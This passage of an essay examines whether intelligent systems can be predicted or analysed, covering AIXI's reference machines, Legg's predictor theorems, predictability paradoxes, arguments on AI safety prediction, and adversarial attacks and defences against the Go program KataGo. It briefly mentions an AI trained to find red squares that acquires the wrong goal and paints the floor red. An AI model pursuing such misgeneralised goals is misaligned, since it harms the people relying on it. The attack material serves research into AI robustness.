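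The measure favours systems that do well across many tasks, so Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. That learner is also far easier to understand than Deep Blue.

### The choice of reference machine

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as nearly parameter-free. Its main remaining parameter is the reference machine, which determines how long each environment's program is. Changing the machine changes every length by at most a constant number of bits, but that can still change a program's weight greatly. In the toy example, a different machine might need 9 bits for the button and 2 for alternation. The alternating agent would then score 0.132 and the agent that always chooses up only 0.007,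 reversing their order.

Now suppose the original machine also has a one-bit program for a fourth environment, in which choosing up in the first turn permanently ends all rewards, and choosing down brings a total reward of 1 whatever happens later. The agent that always chooses down now scores 0.501, while the one that tries up first stays at 0.146. Leike and Hutter prove that, for any version of AIXI, one can similarly find a reference machine by whose standard that version scores almost nothing while some other agent scores almost the maximum.

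Leike and Hutter also show that the choice of reference machine can make AIXI itself act badly. For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", they construct a machine that gives a very high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. While AIXI follows the policy, this environment looks exactly like the normal mixture of environments, so AIXI never sees evidence against it. In one version of the construction, AIXI gives this environment a weight of about 99 per cent. Departing from the policy can then bring at most 1 per cent of the maximum reward, so AIXI keeps following the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. They call this a *dogmatic prior*. Programs written for the ordinary machine need only seven extra bits to run on the altered one.

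A dogmatic prior can make AIXI predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. A pure predictor does not have this problem because the data correct it whatever it predicts, whereas an agent gets no data about an action it never tries. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can reduce the problem. But Leike and Hutter point out that one agent designed to explore enough must take actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

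They consider such reference machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents. That may be true of the machines people would choose, but the theorems do not guarantee it.

AIXI is therefore a weak counterexample to the claim that whatever people can fully analyse is too simple to be intelligent. Its formula specifies an agent only once somebody chooses a reference machine, and some choices produce an agent that is stupid by any ordinary standard. Its perfect score is not independent evidence of intelligence, because the measure comes from AIXI's own equations and AIXI achieves the maximum only when it and the measure use the same machine. People also have not fully analysed AIXI. They can prove general properties of its behaviour, but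 they usually cannot work out its next action. They can predict it under a dogmatic prior by running the policy that AIXI copies, but then any competence comes from that policy.

### Other definitions

In Turing's 1950 test, judges exchange typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judges cannot reliably tell which is which. The test ignores how the machine works and whether anybody understands it. This leaves the claim open to evidence, since somebody might build a program that passes and that people can fully analyse. Legg and Hutter object that the test measures resemblance to people. In one contest, a judge mistook a human participant for a machine, reasoning that no person would know so much about Shakespeare.

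Other definitions require a broad range of human-level abilities. In 2003 Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed that an agent is intelligent if and only if it excels at all established tests of human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, similarly divides human cognition into ten equally weighted areas and sets the standard at the level of a well-educated adult. These definitions also leave the claim open, but any fixed list of tests encourages narrow solutions. Legg and Hutter warn that a collection of special-purpose algorithms might get a respectable IQ score and be nearly useless for anything else. People could understand every algorithm in such a collection, but that would be a poor refutation of the claim. *From AGI to ASI* avoids a human standard by using the Legg–Hutter score, which has no ceiling at human level.

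In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice. A stored list of answers doesn't qualify, however good the answers are. This removes the easiest counterexamples to the claim that intelligent systems can't be predicted without running them, but the claim remains open because a learning algorithm can qualify even if people understand it completely. Legg and Hutter also reward fast learning from data, but they don't count computing resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

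Some accounts make unpredictability part of the definition or try to derive it. Azadi's *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) defines an autonomous agent by three properties: an internal state that does not depend only on current input, actions that come partly from its internal logic, and the ability to sense and change its environment. Azadi then tries to prove that some questions about any such agent's future are undecidable and that its behaviour is computationally irreducible.

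Azadi's proof does not work for every system that fits his definition. A thermostat with a clock seems to have all three properties, but it cannot imitate a universal computer. Azadi excludes such cases by also assuming that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals, including imitating a universal computer, but this is what he wants to prove.

Azadi's definition of irreducibility has a different problem. It counts a process that runs for n steps as irreducible only if the shortest program that turns its input into its output is about n bits long. But the process's own program already does this, so the shortest one cannot be longer. If the process's program has 500 bits, the condition fails once the process runs for many more than 500 steps. No program whose running time keeps growing can meet the condition, which excludes Rule 110, Azadi's example of an irreducible process.

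Azadi also states, within a definition, that AI systems cannot have genuine agency, however complex. Yet an ordinary program can have the three properties he starts with. His exclusion of AI is therefore a stipulation and does not follow from the theorems.

### The AI effect and a giant lookup table

People often implicitly define intelligence to exclude what they understand. In what researchers call the *AI effect*, people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once they understand how a machine does it. Turing remarked in a 1948 report that people are little tempted to imagine intelligence in something whose behaviour they can explain and predict. Legg and Hutter note that people once considered memory and arithmetic hallmarks of intelligence but now consider them trivial for a machine.

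Such changes of mind can be reasonable. Chess programs play extremely well without being able to do much else, which is a good reason to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence. But if understanding a system is enough to disqualify it as intelligent, then the claim that intelligent systems are beyond understanding is true by definition, and no discovery could refute it.

The philosopher Ned Block's imaginary conversation machine is a good test case for definitions of intelligence. The machine has a table that lists everything a judge might have typed so far, with a sensible reply to each entry. It looks up what the judge has typed and prints the reply. If a judge can type 500 characters from a set of 30, the table needs more than 10⁷³⁸ rows, so nobody could build it. But the machine would pass Turing's test, and anyone can understand how it works.

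Legg and Hutter accept that an agent that performs well across a huge range of environments is intelligent, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Chollet's definition excludes the table because it never learns anything. Someone under the influence of the AI effect would also exclude it, but because it is plain how the table works. Chollet's reason would still apply if nobody knew how the machine worked, whereas the AI effect would exclude any machine, including one that learned, as soon as somebody explained it.

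Even if the table counts as intelligent, it refutes the claim only in a weak sense. All the skill went into filling in the table, so knowing how the machine finds a reply does not help anyone predict the reply without looking it up.

Leike and Hutter prove that a table can also come close to AIXI's score, because discounting makes distant rewards almost irrelevant. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, a table of AIXI's first 20 actions comes within a millionth of its score. With two possible actions and four possible percepts, the table has about 370 billion one-bit entries and would fit on a memory stick, but no general method can fill in such tables.

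### Three senses of "simple"

These examples show that "too simple to be intelligent" can mean at least three things: that a system has a short description, that it takes little compute to run, or that a person can easily follow what it does.

| System | Short to state | Cheap to run | Easy to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Yes, given a reference machine | No, impossible | The procedure is, but its choices are not |
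| Block's table | No | Yes, if it existed | The procedure is, but the replies need not be |
| Chess endgame table | Yes | Yes, once built | The procedure is, but many moves are not |

A chess endgame table stores the result of best play for every position with a small number of pieces. A short program can produce it by starting from all the checkmates and working backwards, though this takes a lot of computation. A program that looks up each move in the finished table plays perfectly. Some wins with seven pieces take more than 500 moves, and even grandmasters struggle to see the point of many of the moves. People can therefore prove that every move is correct without being able to explain it in terms of a plan.

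Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of the shortest program that produces an output, but not how long that program runs. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that people would not usually call a very short program simple if it took an enormous time to run. In 1973, Leonid Levin introduced an alternative that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. A 100-bit program that runs for 2⁵⁰ steps then counts as 150 bits. This measure is computable, and José Hernández-Orallo used it to build an intelligence test in which people continue sequences such as *a*, *d*, *g*, *j*.

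Dyson's law is about the third kind of simplicity, being simple enough to understand. A system that has a short description or takes little computation to run may still be hard to understand. Similarly, a proof that intelligent systems need long programs would not show that people cannot understand them. This limits what follows from Shane Legg's theorem that strong sequence predictors must be complex.

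## Why strong sequence predictors must be complex

Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) comes closest to proving that any system people can fully analyse is too simple to be intelligent. Legg proved that no short program can learn every reasonably simple pattern, and that a given set of axioms cannot prove that any particular program's ability exceeds a certain level. He applied both results to intelligent agents as well, because an agent that seeks rewards has to predict which actions will bring them.

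### What it means to learn a sequence

Legg's predictor is a program that receives the first bits of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next bit. It must always answer eventually, but it may use any finite amount of time and memory. It *learns* a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right, though nobody has to know when that point has come. Legg considers only sequences that some program can write out. He measures sequences and predictors by their Kolmogorov complexity, which for a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses.

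A predictor can be far simpler than the sequences it learns. One that always guesses 0 learns every sequence that starts with a million random bits and then continues with 0s forever. For any single sequence, there is a predictor that never errs because it contains the program that generates the sequence. The difficulty comes when one predictor has to learn all the sequences up to a given complexity.

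### The sequence that does the opposite

Consider a predictor with three rules:

- With fewer than two bits to go on, guess 0.
- If the last two bits are the same, guess that bit again.
- If they differ, guess the opposite of the last bit.

It learns any sequence that eventually stays constant or alternates. To defeat it, ask for its guess, write down the other bit, and repeat.

| Bits so far | Guess | Next bit |
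|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 |
| 1100 | 0 | 1 |
| 11001 | 0 | 1 |
| 110011 | 1 | 0 |
| 1100110 | 1 | 0 |

The resulting sequence, 11001100..., repeats 1100 forever, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. A fourth rule could recognise this pattern, but choosing the opposite of each bit the new predictor predicts would produce another sequence that it gets entirely wrong.

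A program that writes the opposite sequence needs only the predictor's code and a short loop that runs it and flips each guess. Suppose the loop takes 100 bits. A 900-bit predictor then fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most 1,000 bits. So a predictor that learns every sequence up to that complexity must have a complexity of more than 900 bits. In general, a predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity *n* must have a complexity of at least *n* minus a constant.

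The philosopher Hilary Putnam used the same device in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version for predictors that state probabilities, in which each next bit is one the predictor considers at most 50 per cent likely. Therefore, no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) extends this conclusion to learning algorithms in general. Ray Solomonoff's prediction method, which AIXI uses, learns every computable sequence, but no program can carry it out. Legg's own contribution was to measure how complex a computable predictor has to be.

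### Complex predictors that are easy to follow

Legg also showed that predictors of about the required size exist. Such a predictor stores *h*, the number of programs of up to *n* bits that keep writing bits forever. To guess the next bit, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side until *h* of them have written enough bits, then uses the next bit of the first one that agrees with the data so far. As the data grow, the programs that eventually stop writing drop out, leaving only the *h* that never stop. Storing *h* takes about *n* bits, so for *n* = 1,000 the predictor has about 1,020 bits plus a constant.

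No program can calculate *h* for every *n*. If one could, the predictor would need to contain only *n*, which takes 20 bits when *n* is a million, and Legg's theorem rules out such a short predictor. So for large *n*, the predictor exists, but nobody knows how to find the right *h*.

The procedure is easy to understand, and nearly all its complexity is in one long number. A theory of prediction can therefore have high Kolmogorov complexity without being hard to analyse, although Legg argues that highly complex theories will be very hard to analyse. His theorem also does not imply that AI systems must become harder to interpret as they improve.

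The sequences that demand complex predictors also take an enormous amount of computation to produce. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose *n*th bit some program can reach in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing *n* bits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far. It can fail only on sequences that keep exceeding the time limit. At that limit, a computer that took a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to reach the hundredth bit. The sequence formed by reversing each of the predictor's predictions keeps exceeding the limit, because computing each bit requires running the predictor first.

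Legg proved that a program that fits in a few sentences learns every sequence that anyone could generate at any length. The program is useless in practice because its 101st guess could take more than 10⁶⁰ steps. Legg notes that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include computing time, provided that flipping a bit adds little complexity. By such a measure, a strong predictor could be short if it were slow enough. Predictors that people can use have to be fast, so the sequences made by flipping their guesses, such as 1100 repeated, are also fast to generate.

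### What a formal system cannot certify

Legg's second theorem adapts Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, published in the early 1970s. Chaitin proved that for any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic, such as ZF, there is a number *L* such that the system cannot prove that any specific string has complexity greater than *L*, even though all but finitely many strings do.

The proof again constructs a program that contradicts the claim. Suppose the axioms, rules of inference and instructions for searching through proofs take 5,000 bits in total. The program searches for a proof that some string has a complexity above 6,000 bits, then prints that string. Specifying the number 6,000 adds about 13 bits. If the search succeeded, a program of about 5,013 bits would print a string that had been proved to have no program of 6,000 bits or fewer. A consistent system therefore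 contains no such proof.

The figure of 5,000 bits for ZF with the axiom of choice is an illustration from *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025). *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives a rough upper estimate of 100,000 bits for the limit in most natural cases. A string of 101,000 coin tosses will almost certainly have a complexity above even this limit, but ZF will not prove that it does. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) shows that an algorithm can compute a suitable limit from a system's axioms, but that no single algorithm can produce, for every such system, a string whose complexity exceeds that limit.

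Chaitin took his theorem to mean that a system cannot prove a string to be more complex than the system itself. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports Panu Raatikainen's main objection that this limit depends heavily on the reference machine. The limit is therefore a poor measure of how strong the axioms are.

Legg's version uses a program that searches for a proof that some specific predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*, then prints that predictor. The program's length grows only with the number of digits in *n*, but the first theorem requires the predictor to have a complexity of about *n*. Once *n* is large enough, the program is too short to print such a predictor, so the formal system contains no such proof. Legg puts this limit on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and machine, but gives no calculation. He assumes only that the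 system is consistent, but his argument needs it to prove no false statements about what a predictor can learn, because a consistent system might still "prove" that a weak predictor is strong.

Strong predictors therefore exist beyond the limit, but the system cannot prove that any particular one is strong. It can prove that Legg's counting predictor works if *h* is right, but not which *h* is right. Legg concludes that mathematics cannot discover these predictors and that developing very general ones must become mainly experimental. But running a predictor cannot prove that it is strong either, because no finite run can show that it has made its last mistake.

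In both theorems, a predictor fails if it misses even one sequence in an enormous class, however well it does on the rest. The theorems don't cover how often a predictor is right on average, how soon it learns, or how it performs on the sequences that people want to predict. People can still prove weaker guarantees, as Legg did for his short but slow predictor.

### A civilisation in 400 bits

*Complexity and Intelligence*, a 2008 essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses a similar argument about self-improving machines. A program without outside input cannot increase its own Kolmogorov complexity, and a program that solves the halting problem for all machines up to some size must have a Kolmogorov complexity of about that size. Some people conclude from this that an AI sealed off from the world cannot make itself more intelligent.

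Yudkowsky accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion. The limit is an upper bound on what a program of a given complexity could solve, and most programs solve far less. He would be astonished if any 500-state Turing machine could settle the halting problem for all machines of up to 50 states. Extra complexity doesn't by itself bring extra ability, since adding random bits would increase a program's complexity without helping it solve anything.

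He then imagines a program of 400 bits that simulates a vast universe with simple laws. Life evolves there and eventually produces a civilisation that spans galaxies. Everything this civilisation ever learns is part of the output of a 400-bit program, so the complexity of the whole output is at most 400 bits.

Yudkowsky's example is compatible with Legg's theorem. A predictor that consulted this civilisation would still fail on some sequence only slightly more complex than itself, and Yudkowsky agrees that other 400-bit machines could baffle it. But such a failure would be a poor reason to call the civilisation unintelligent, because Legg's standard for a powerful predictor is stricter than what people normally mean by intelligence.

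A short program for a universe is not a short program for any one mind in it. Describing one mind also requires specifying where it is, which Yudkowsky notes may take far more bits than describing the universe. His other example avoids this problem because the program simulates 10⁴⁴ competing organisms and prints the winner, so the winner can be no more complex than the code for the contest.

It remains a conjecture that a few hundred bits are enough for intelligence, since nobody has run either program and artificial evolution has so far tended to stop producing anything new. Yudkowsky's examples do show that Kolmogorov complexity gives no reason to rule it out. Even if a 400-bit program would produce a civilisation, someone could read the whole program without realising this.

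### Defying a prediction

Legg's opposite sequence depends on a program that contains a copy of the predictor. Philosophers have discussed a version in which someone instead tells an agent what it will do. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, adapts this version from Michael Scriven. Someone who claims to know all the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe predicts one of your voluntary actions and tells you before you act. If you have decided to do the opposite of whatever you hear, nothing seems to prevent you from doing so.

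In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael considers a device built to act against any prediction revealed to it. Such a device needs no free will, or even a mind. A lamp could do this by reading a word on a card, staying off if the word is "on" and lighting up if it is "off". Even a being with perfect knowledge of every particle could not write a correct prediction on the card. But it could work out privately that it will write "on" and that the lamp will stay off. A bystander who sees the card can predict what the lamp will do just as easily.

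Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, distinguish between predicting the universe from outside and from within. If the universe is deterministic, an outside observer could in principle predict everything that happens, but it does not follow that a part of the universe could. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) denies that the paradox has any implications for determinism or for the predictability of deterministic systems. This seems right for the lamp, because the fact that no correct card can be written does not show how hard the lamp is to predict by other means.

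### Predicting one's own decisions

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) applies the do-the-opposite argument to speed. He treats a decider as a program that receives a yes-or-no question and either answers it or never reaches a decision. The halting problem implies that no method can predict every decider's answer to every question. Real decisions have deadlines, however, so Lloyd also considers deciders whose answer counts as "no" if they have not answered by the deadline. Running such a decider until the deadline reveals its answer.

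Lloyd then shows that no general method can always get the answer sooner, by adding a deadline to the diagonal argument for the halting problem. If some method could predict every decider's answer by the deadline, one could build a decider that runs the method on itself and gives the opposite answer. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so this decider would also meet the deadline, and the method would be wrong about it.

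Any general method of predicting decisions must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider. A decider that tries to foresee its own choice by simulating its reasoning also takes longer, since it has to do all the reasoning and run the simulation as well. Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free even if physical laws determine their decisions.

Lloyd goes too far when he adds that predicting a decision takes, on average, at least as much effort as making it. The proof shows only that each general method is too slow for some decision, using a decider constructed to defy that method. It also counts computing steps, so a faster machine could still finish first. Lloyd himself gives an example of much easier prediction. For years he studied the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, felt that he might choose anything, and ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew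 what he would have without simulating his reasoning, because she had seen him order before.

Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, object that speed is irrelevant to free will. They imagine scanning a cook and his flat overnight and having a computer locked in a safe simulate what he will make for breakfast. If the computer predicts correctly, whether it finished before or after he ate cannot affect whether he chose freely. They think it matters more whether the computer had to reproduce the thoughts and feelings that led to his choice.

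Krumm and Müller conjecture that a universal Turing machine can reproduce the output of most other machines only by some form of step-by-step simulation, however long it takes. If they are right, a general-purpose method for exact prediction would mostly amount to running the system in another form. They have not proved the conjecture or settled on a precise statement of it. Even if true, it would still allow inexact predictions and methods designed for one particular system, such as Michel's short calculation for the five-state busy beaver champion.

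## Chess and Go programs, whose results are easier to predict than their moves

Like Lloyd's wife at the restaurant, people can predict the result of a strong chess program's game without following its reasoning. They rarely foresee its next move, but they expect it to win.

In *Vingean uncertainty*, Yudkowsky names this state of mind after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who thought that no author could write convincingly about minds greater than his own. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers wanted a better player than themselves, so they had to give up predicting its moves. They still knew that it would choose moves in order to win, and the stronger they made it, the surer they could be that it would win.

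Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves you give every legal move a probability. If there are twenty legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, each gets 5 per cent. Suppose also that another player, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random with exactly your probabilities. You then have the same expectations about both players' moves at every turn, yet you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect that it found something you missed, whereas you would suspect a blunder if RandomBlue made the same move. Since your move probabilities are the same for both players, your forecast of the result must also draw on what you know about how Deep Blue chooses its moves and how it has done against other players.

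Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* qualifies the argument about moves, stating that programmers lose the ability to predict the exact moves "without machine aid". A weak player who has the program and a computer can run a copy with the same settings and random numbers, and read off each move before the original makes it. She can then also play as well as the program by copying its moves.

This argument does not prove that running the program is the only way to get its moves. A shortcut to Deep Blue's moves would be a faster program that plays equally well, and the argument doesn't rule out such a program. Chess programs on ordinary laptops now play better than Deep Blue did, though they don't reproduce its exact moves.

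### Elo ratings

Chess players have a standard way of predicting results without predicting moves, the rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 1/10, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or 10/11. For a lead of 200 points, it is 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 0.76. Over a hundred games that means about 76 points, which might be 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. The formula gives a statistical prediction and does not distinguish between these.

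The ratings come from past games. After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed multiple of the difference between the actual and the expected score. If the multiple is 20, a player with an expected score of 0.76 gains 4.8 points for a win and loses 15.2 for a defeat. An Elo forecast is therefore a form of sampling, since people run the players against each other and extrapolate from the results.

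The rating formula also applies to players who have never met. If A is rated 200 points above B, and B 200 above C, the formula gives A an expected score of 10/11 against C. This assumes that a single number captures each player's strength, so that no player's style gives them an extra advantage against particular opponents.

The training site for KataGo, an open-source Go program, calculates ratings from about two million games between different versions of the program. According to the site, these ratings may be slightly inflated because the versions have played only one another. The site uses a variety of opponents to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects.

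### Yampolskiy's proof

In Mind Matters' *How Do We Know What Superintelligent AI Will Do?*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turns the argument about moves into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, he argues, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

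The proof's weak step is inferring that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system. The chess player with a copy of the program can predict every move but is still a weak player without the computer. If "person" means an unaided person, the proof shows at most that nobody can predict all the decisions in their head. People could still predict many of them. For example, a beginner can often foresee that a grandmaster will recapture a queen.

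Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions a system will take, and he claims to prove only that. He accepts that people can do better than chance and can often predict outcomes. Yet he concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", which is a claim about outcomes rather than actions.

He does offer a reason to connect them. Knowing the goal is not enough, he writes, because there are infinitely many ways to reach it and most have undesirable side effects. This is a good objection to relying on the chess example, because a chess player who predicts that Deep Blue will win does not care how it wins, but people would care very much how an AI system cured a disease.

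People can sometimes know the limits of a system's actions without predicting the actions themselves. Yudkowsky (2015) notes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice who cannot imagine every move a chess program might play still knows that it won't upset the board, because the program can only output moves. Melo and colleagues' filter, which replaces any output that fails a test, works on the same principle. Such limits hold however cleverly the system chooses among the permitted outputs, but they protect people only if those outputs are harmless.

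### The prediction problem

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a more ambitious argument in the forum essay *Pessimism about AI Safety*. They define the *prediction problem* as finding ways to tell whether running an AI system will lead to outcomes in some target set, such as those in which humanity survives. They agree that safety does not require predicting every output, but they ask whether anyone can predict even the outcomes.

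Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that predicting a system's results from its goal assumes what it is supposed to show. They are answering the argument that nobody needs to predict the next move of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, if that move will bring it closer to winning. If a system's goal is just a summary of what it tends to do, one has to predict its behaviour to know its goal. If the system acquired its goal in training, it may have acquired the wrong one. For example, a robot trained to find the red square in a maze might start painting the floor red when someone gives it paint. Engineers would know a system's goal if they could write it in directly, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no prospect of this for the kind of system that might become generally intelligent.

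They do not base their pessimism on the halting problem, because the same reasoning would rule out reliable calculators. Instead they argue from deliberation, the weighing of reasons for and against an action:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before deliberating.
2. If a method existed for predicting whether a sufficiently intelligent system will act safely, the system could apply it to itself and so predict the result of deliberations that bear on safety.
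3. So no such method exists.

The first premise is plausible for predictions of the exact result, because someone who already knows for certain what they will decide has nothing left to deliberate about. But a safety prediction may state only a bound on what the system will do. A chess program's code guarantees that its move will be legal, yet the program still has to search for a good one. If a system's design excludes an action in this way, the system can know that it won't take that action and still have plenty to deliberate about. The argument applies only to systems whose deliberation could end in either a safe or an unsafe action, and the dispute is over whether every intelligent system must be like that.

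The second premise relies on the method being simpler than the system, so that the system can use it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an outsider might predict a person's choice of dinner from a detailed knowledge of their brain, using more computation than the choice itself takes. Developers could similarly use far more computing power to examine a system than the system itself has. The argument does not rule out predictions that require this much computation, but it gives no reason to think that anyone can make them.

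Their point about learned goals does not depend on the deliberation argument and is harder to answer. It also applies to Go programs, which learn to win by playing against themselves.

### Solved games

*Vingean uncertainty* makes an exception for simple, closed games in which people already know the best play. In one such game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing one, two or three counters can win at once. A player facing four loses, because any move leaves one, two or three for the opponent. A player facing five, six or seven can win by leaving four. Extending this reasoning to larger piles shows that the player to move loses exactly when the number of counters is a multiple of four. From any other number, the winning move is to take the remainder after dividing by four, which is one counter whether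 the pile has 21 or a billion and one. Because this shortcut gives the best move without playing out the game, nobody can be surprisingly good at it.

Nobody has found a rule like this for checkers, but in 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta proved that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. They worked backwards to tabulate the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, and searched forwards from the opening until they reached the table. Proving that a player can at least draw requires only one adequate reply to each of the opponent's moves, so the team could ignore nearly all of the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions.

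Whether such tables count as analysis or as running done in advance depends partly on how the terms are defined. They are analysis in the sense that their entries follow from the rules of the game, and nobody has to play on from a position to find out its result. But filling a table of chess endgames means going through every position in it, much like testing a neural network on every possible input, so the work is done early and stored. The checkers proof avoids much of this work by leaving out positions that a player who follows it will never reach.

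A table of perfect play may also not be enough to predict a program's next move. The table shows which moves preserve the best result, but if there are several, the program's choice depends on its rule for breaking ties.

Tables also let researchers check how well unbeaten programs play. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites a study of awari, a game in which players move seeds around a row of pits. The study compared the two best programs with a database of perfect play and found that one chose a correct move in 82 per cent of cases and the other in 87 per cent. People had assumed that both were almost perfect, and their records against other players had not revealed the errors.

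Go is far from solved. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says he believes the largest solved board is 5 × 5, or possibly 5 × 6, compared with the usual 19 × 19. He had KataGo analyse the 7 × 7 board for months, and it improved by a point or two on lines that people had worked out since the 1990s, but he still calls the outcome a strong program's guess. On 9 × 9, many positions in his collection of openings have estimates such as a 70 per cent chance of winning. If the game were solved, each position would have a definite result instead.

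### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

KataGo combines a neural network with search. The network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and the search tries out possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits* per move. With a few thousand visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

Perfect play in Go is beyond any computer, so people could infer that KataGo had weaknesses without running it. They could not tell how hard the weaknesses would be to find, but they had reason to expect it would be very hard, because a program that plays millions of games against itself should discover the easily found ones and learn to avoid them.

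In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training another program solely to beat it. The program played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves. It could not inspect KataGo's weights, but when planning ahead it could query KataGo's network to estimate how KataGo would reply.

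The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. KataGo had trained under the scoring rules that made this early pass a losing move. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo's code that stopped the program from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

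They repeated the training against the corrected version and got a different attack. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them. The new attacker led KataGo to form a large group of stones that closed into a ring, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 97 per cent of the games. With ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture.

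The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. The attacker's score of 97 per cent against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, so it should be rated above KataGo. The amateurs beat the attacker, so they should be rated above both.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a system is arguably not so intelligent if a less capable one can easily predict its actions. The attacker is a counterexample of sorts. It is far weaker than KataGo at ordinary Go, but it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, roughly but well enough to win. People can exploit the same weakness without using the network. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won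 even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

The prediction that KataGo would win had looked very safe. It rested on millions of games, but hardly any contained large rings of stones, so they provided almost no evidence about such positions. Random sampling shows how often a program wins in the kinds of games sampled. An opponent looking for the program's mistakes does not choose positions at random, and can make a rare failure nearly certain.

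### Attempts at defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version of KataGo, and it won 47 per cent of games with a variation on the same attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other in nine alternating rounds. In the other, they replaced the type of network that KataGo used, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, the type used in language models. They wanted to see whether the local processing was to blame. For each defence they trained new attackers, with these results:

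| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Games won by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Unneeded sacrifice | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the last-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
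| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the sacrifice attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating positions.

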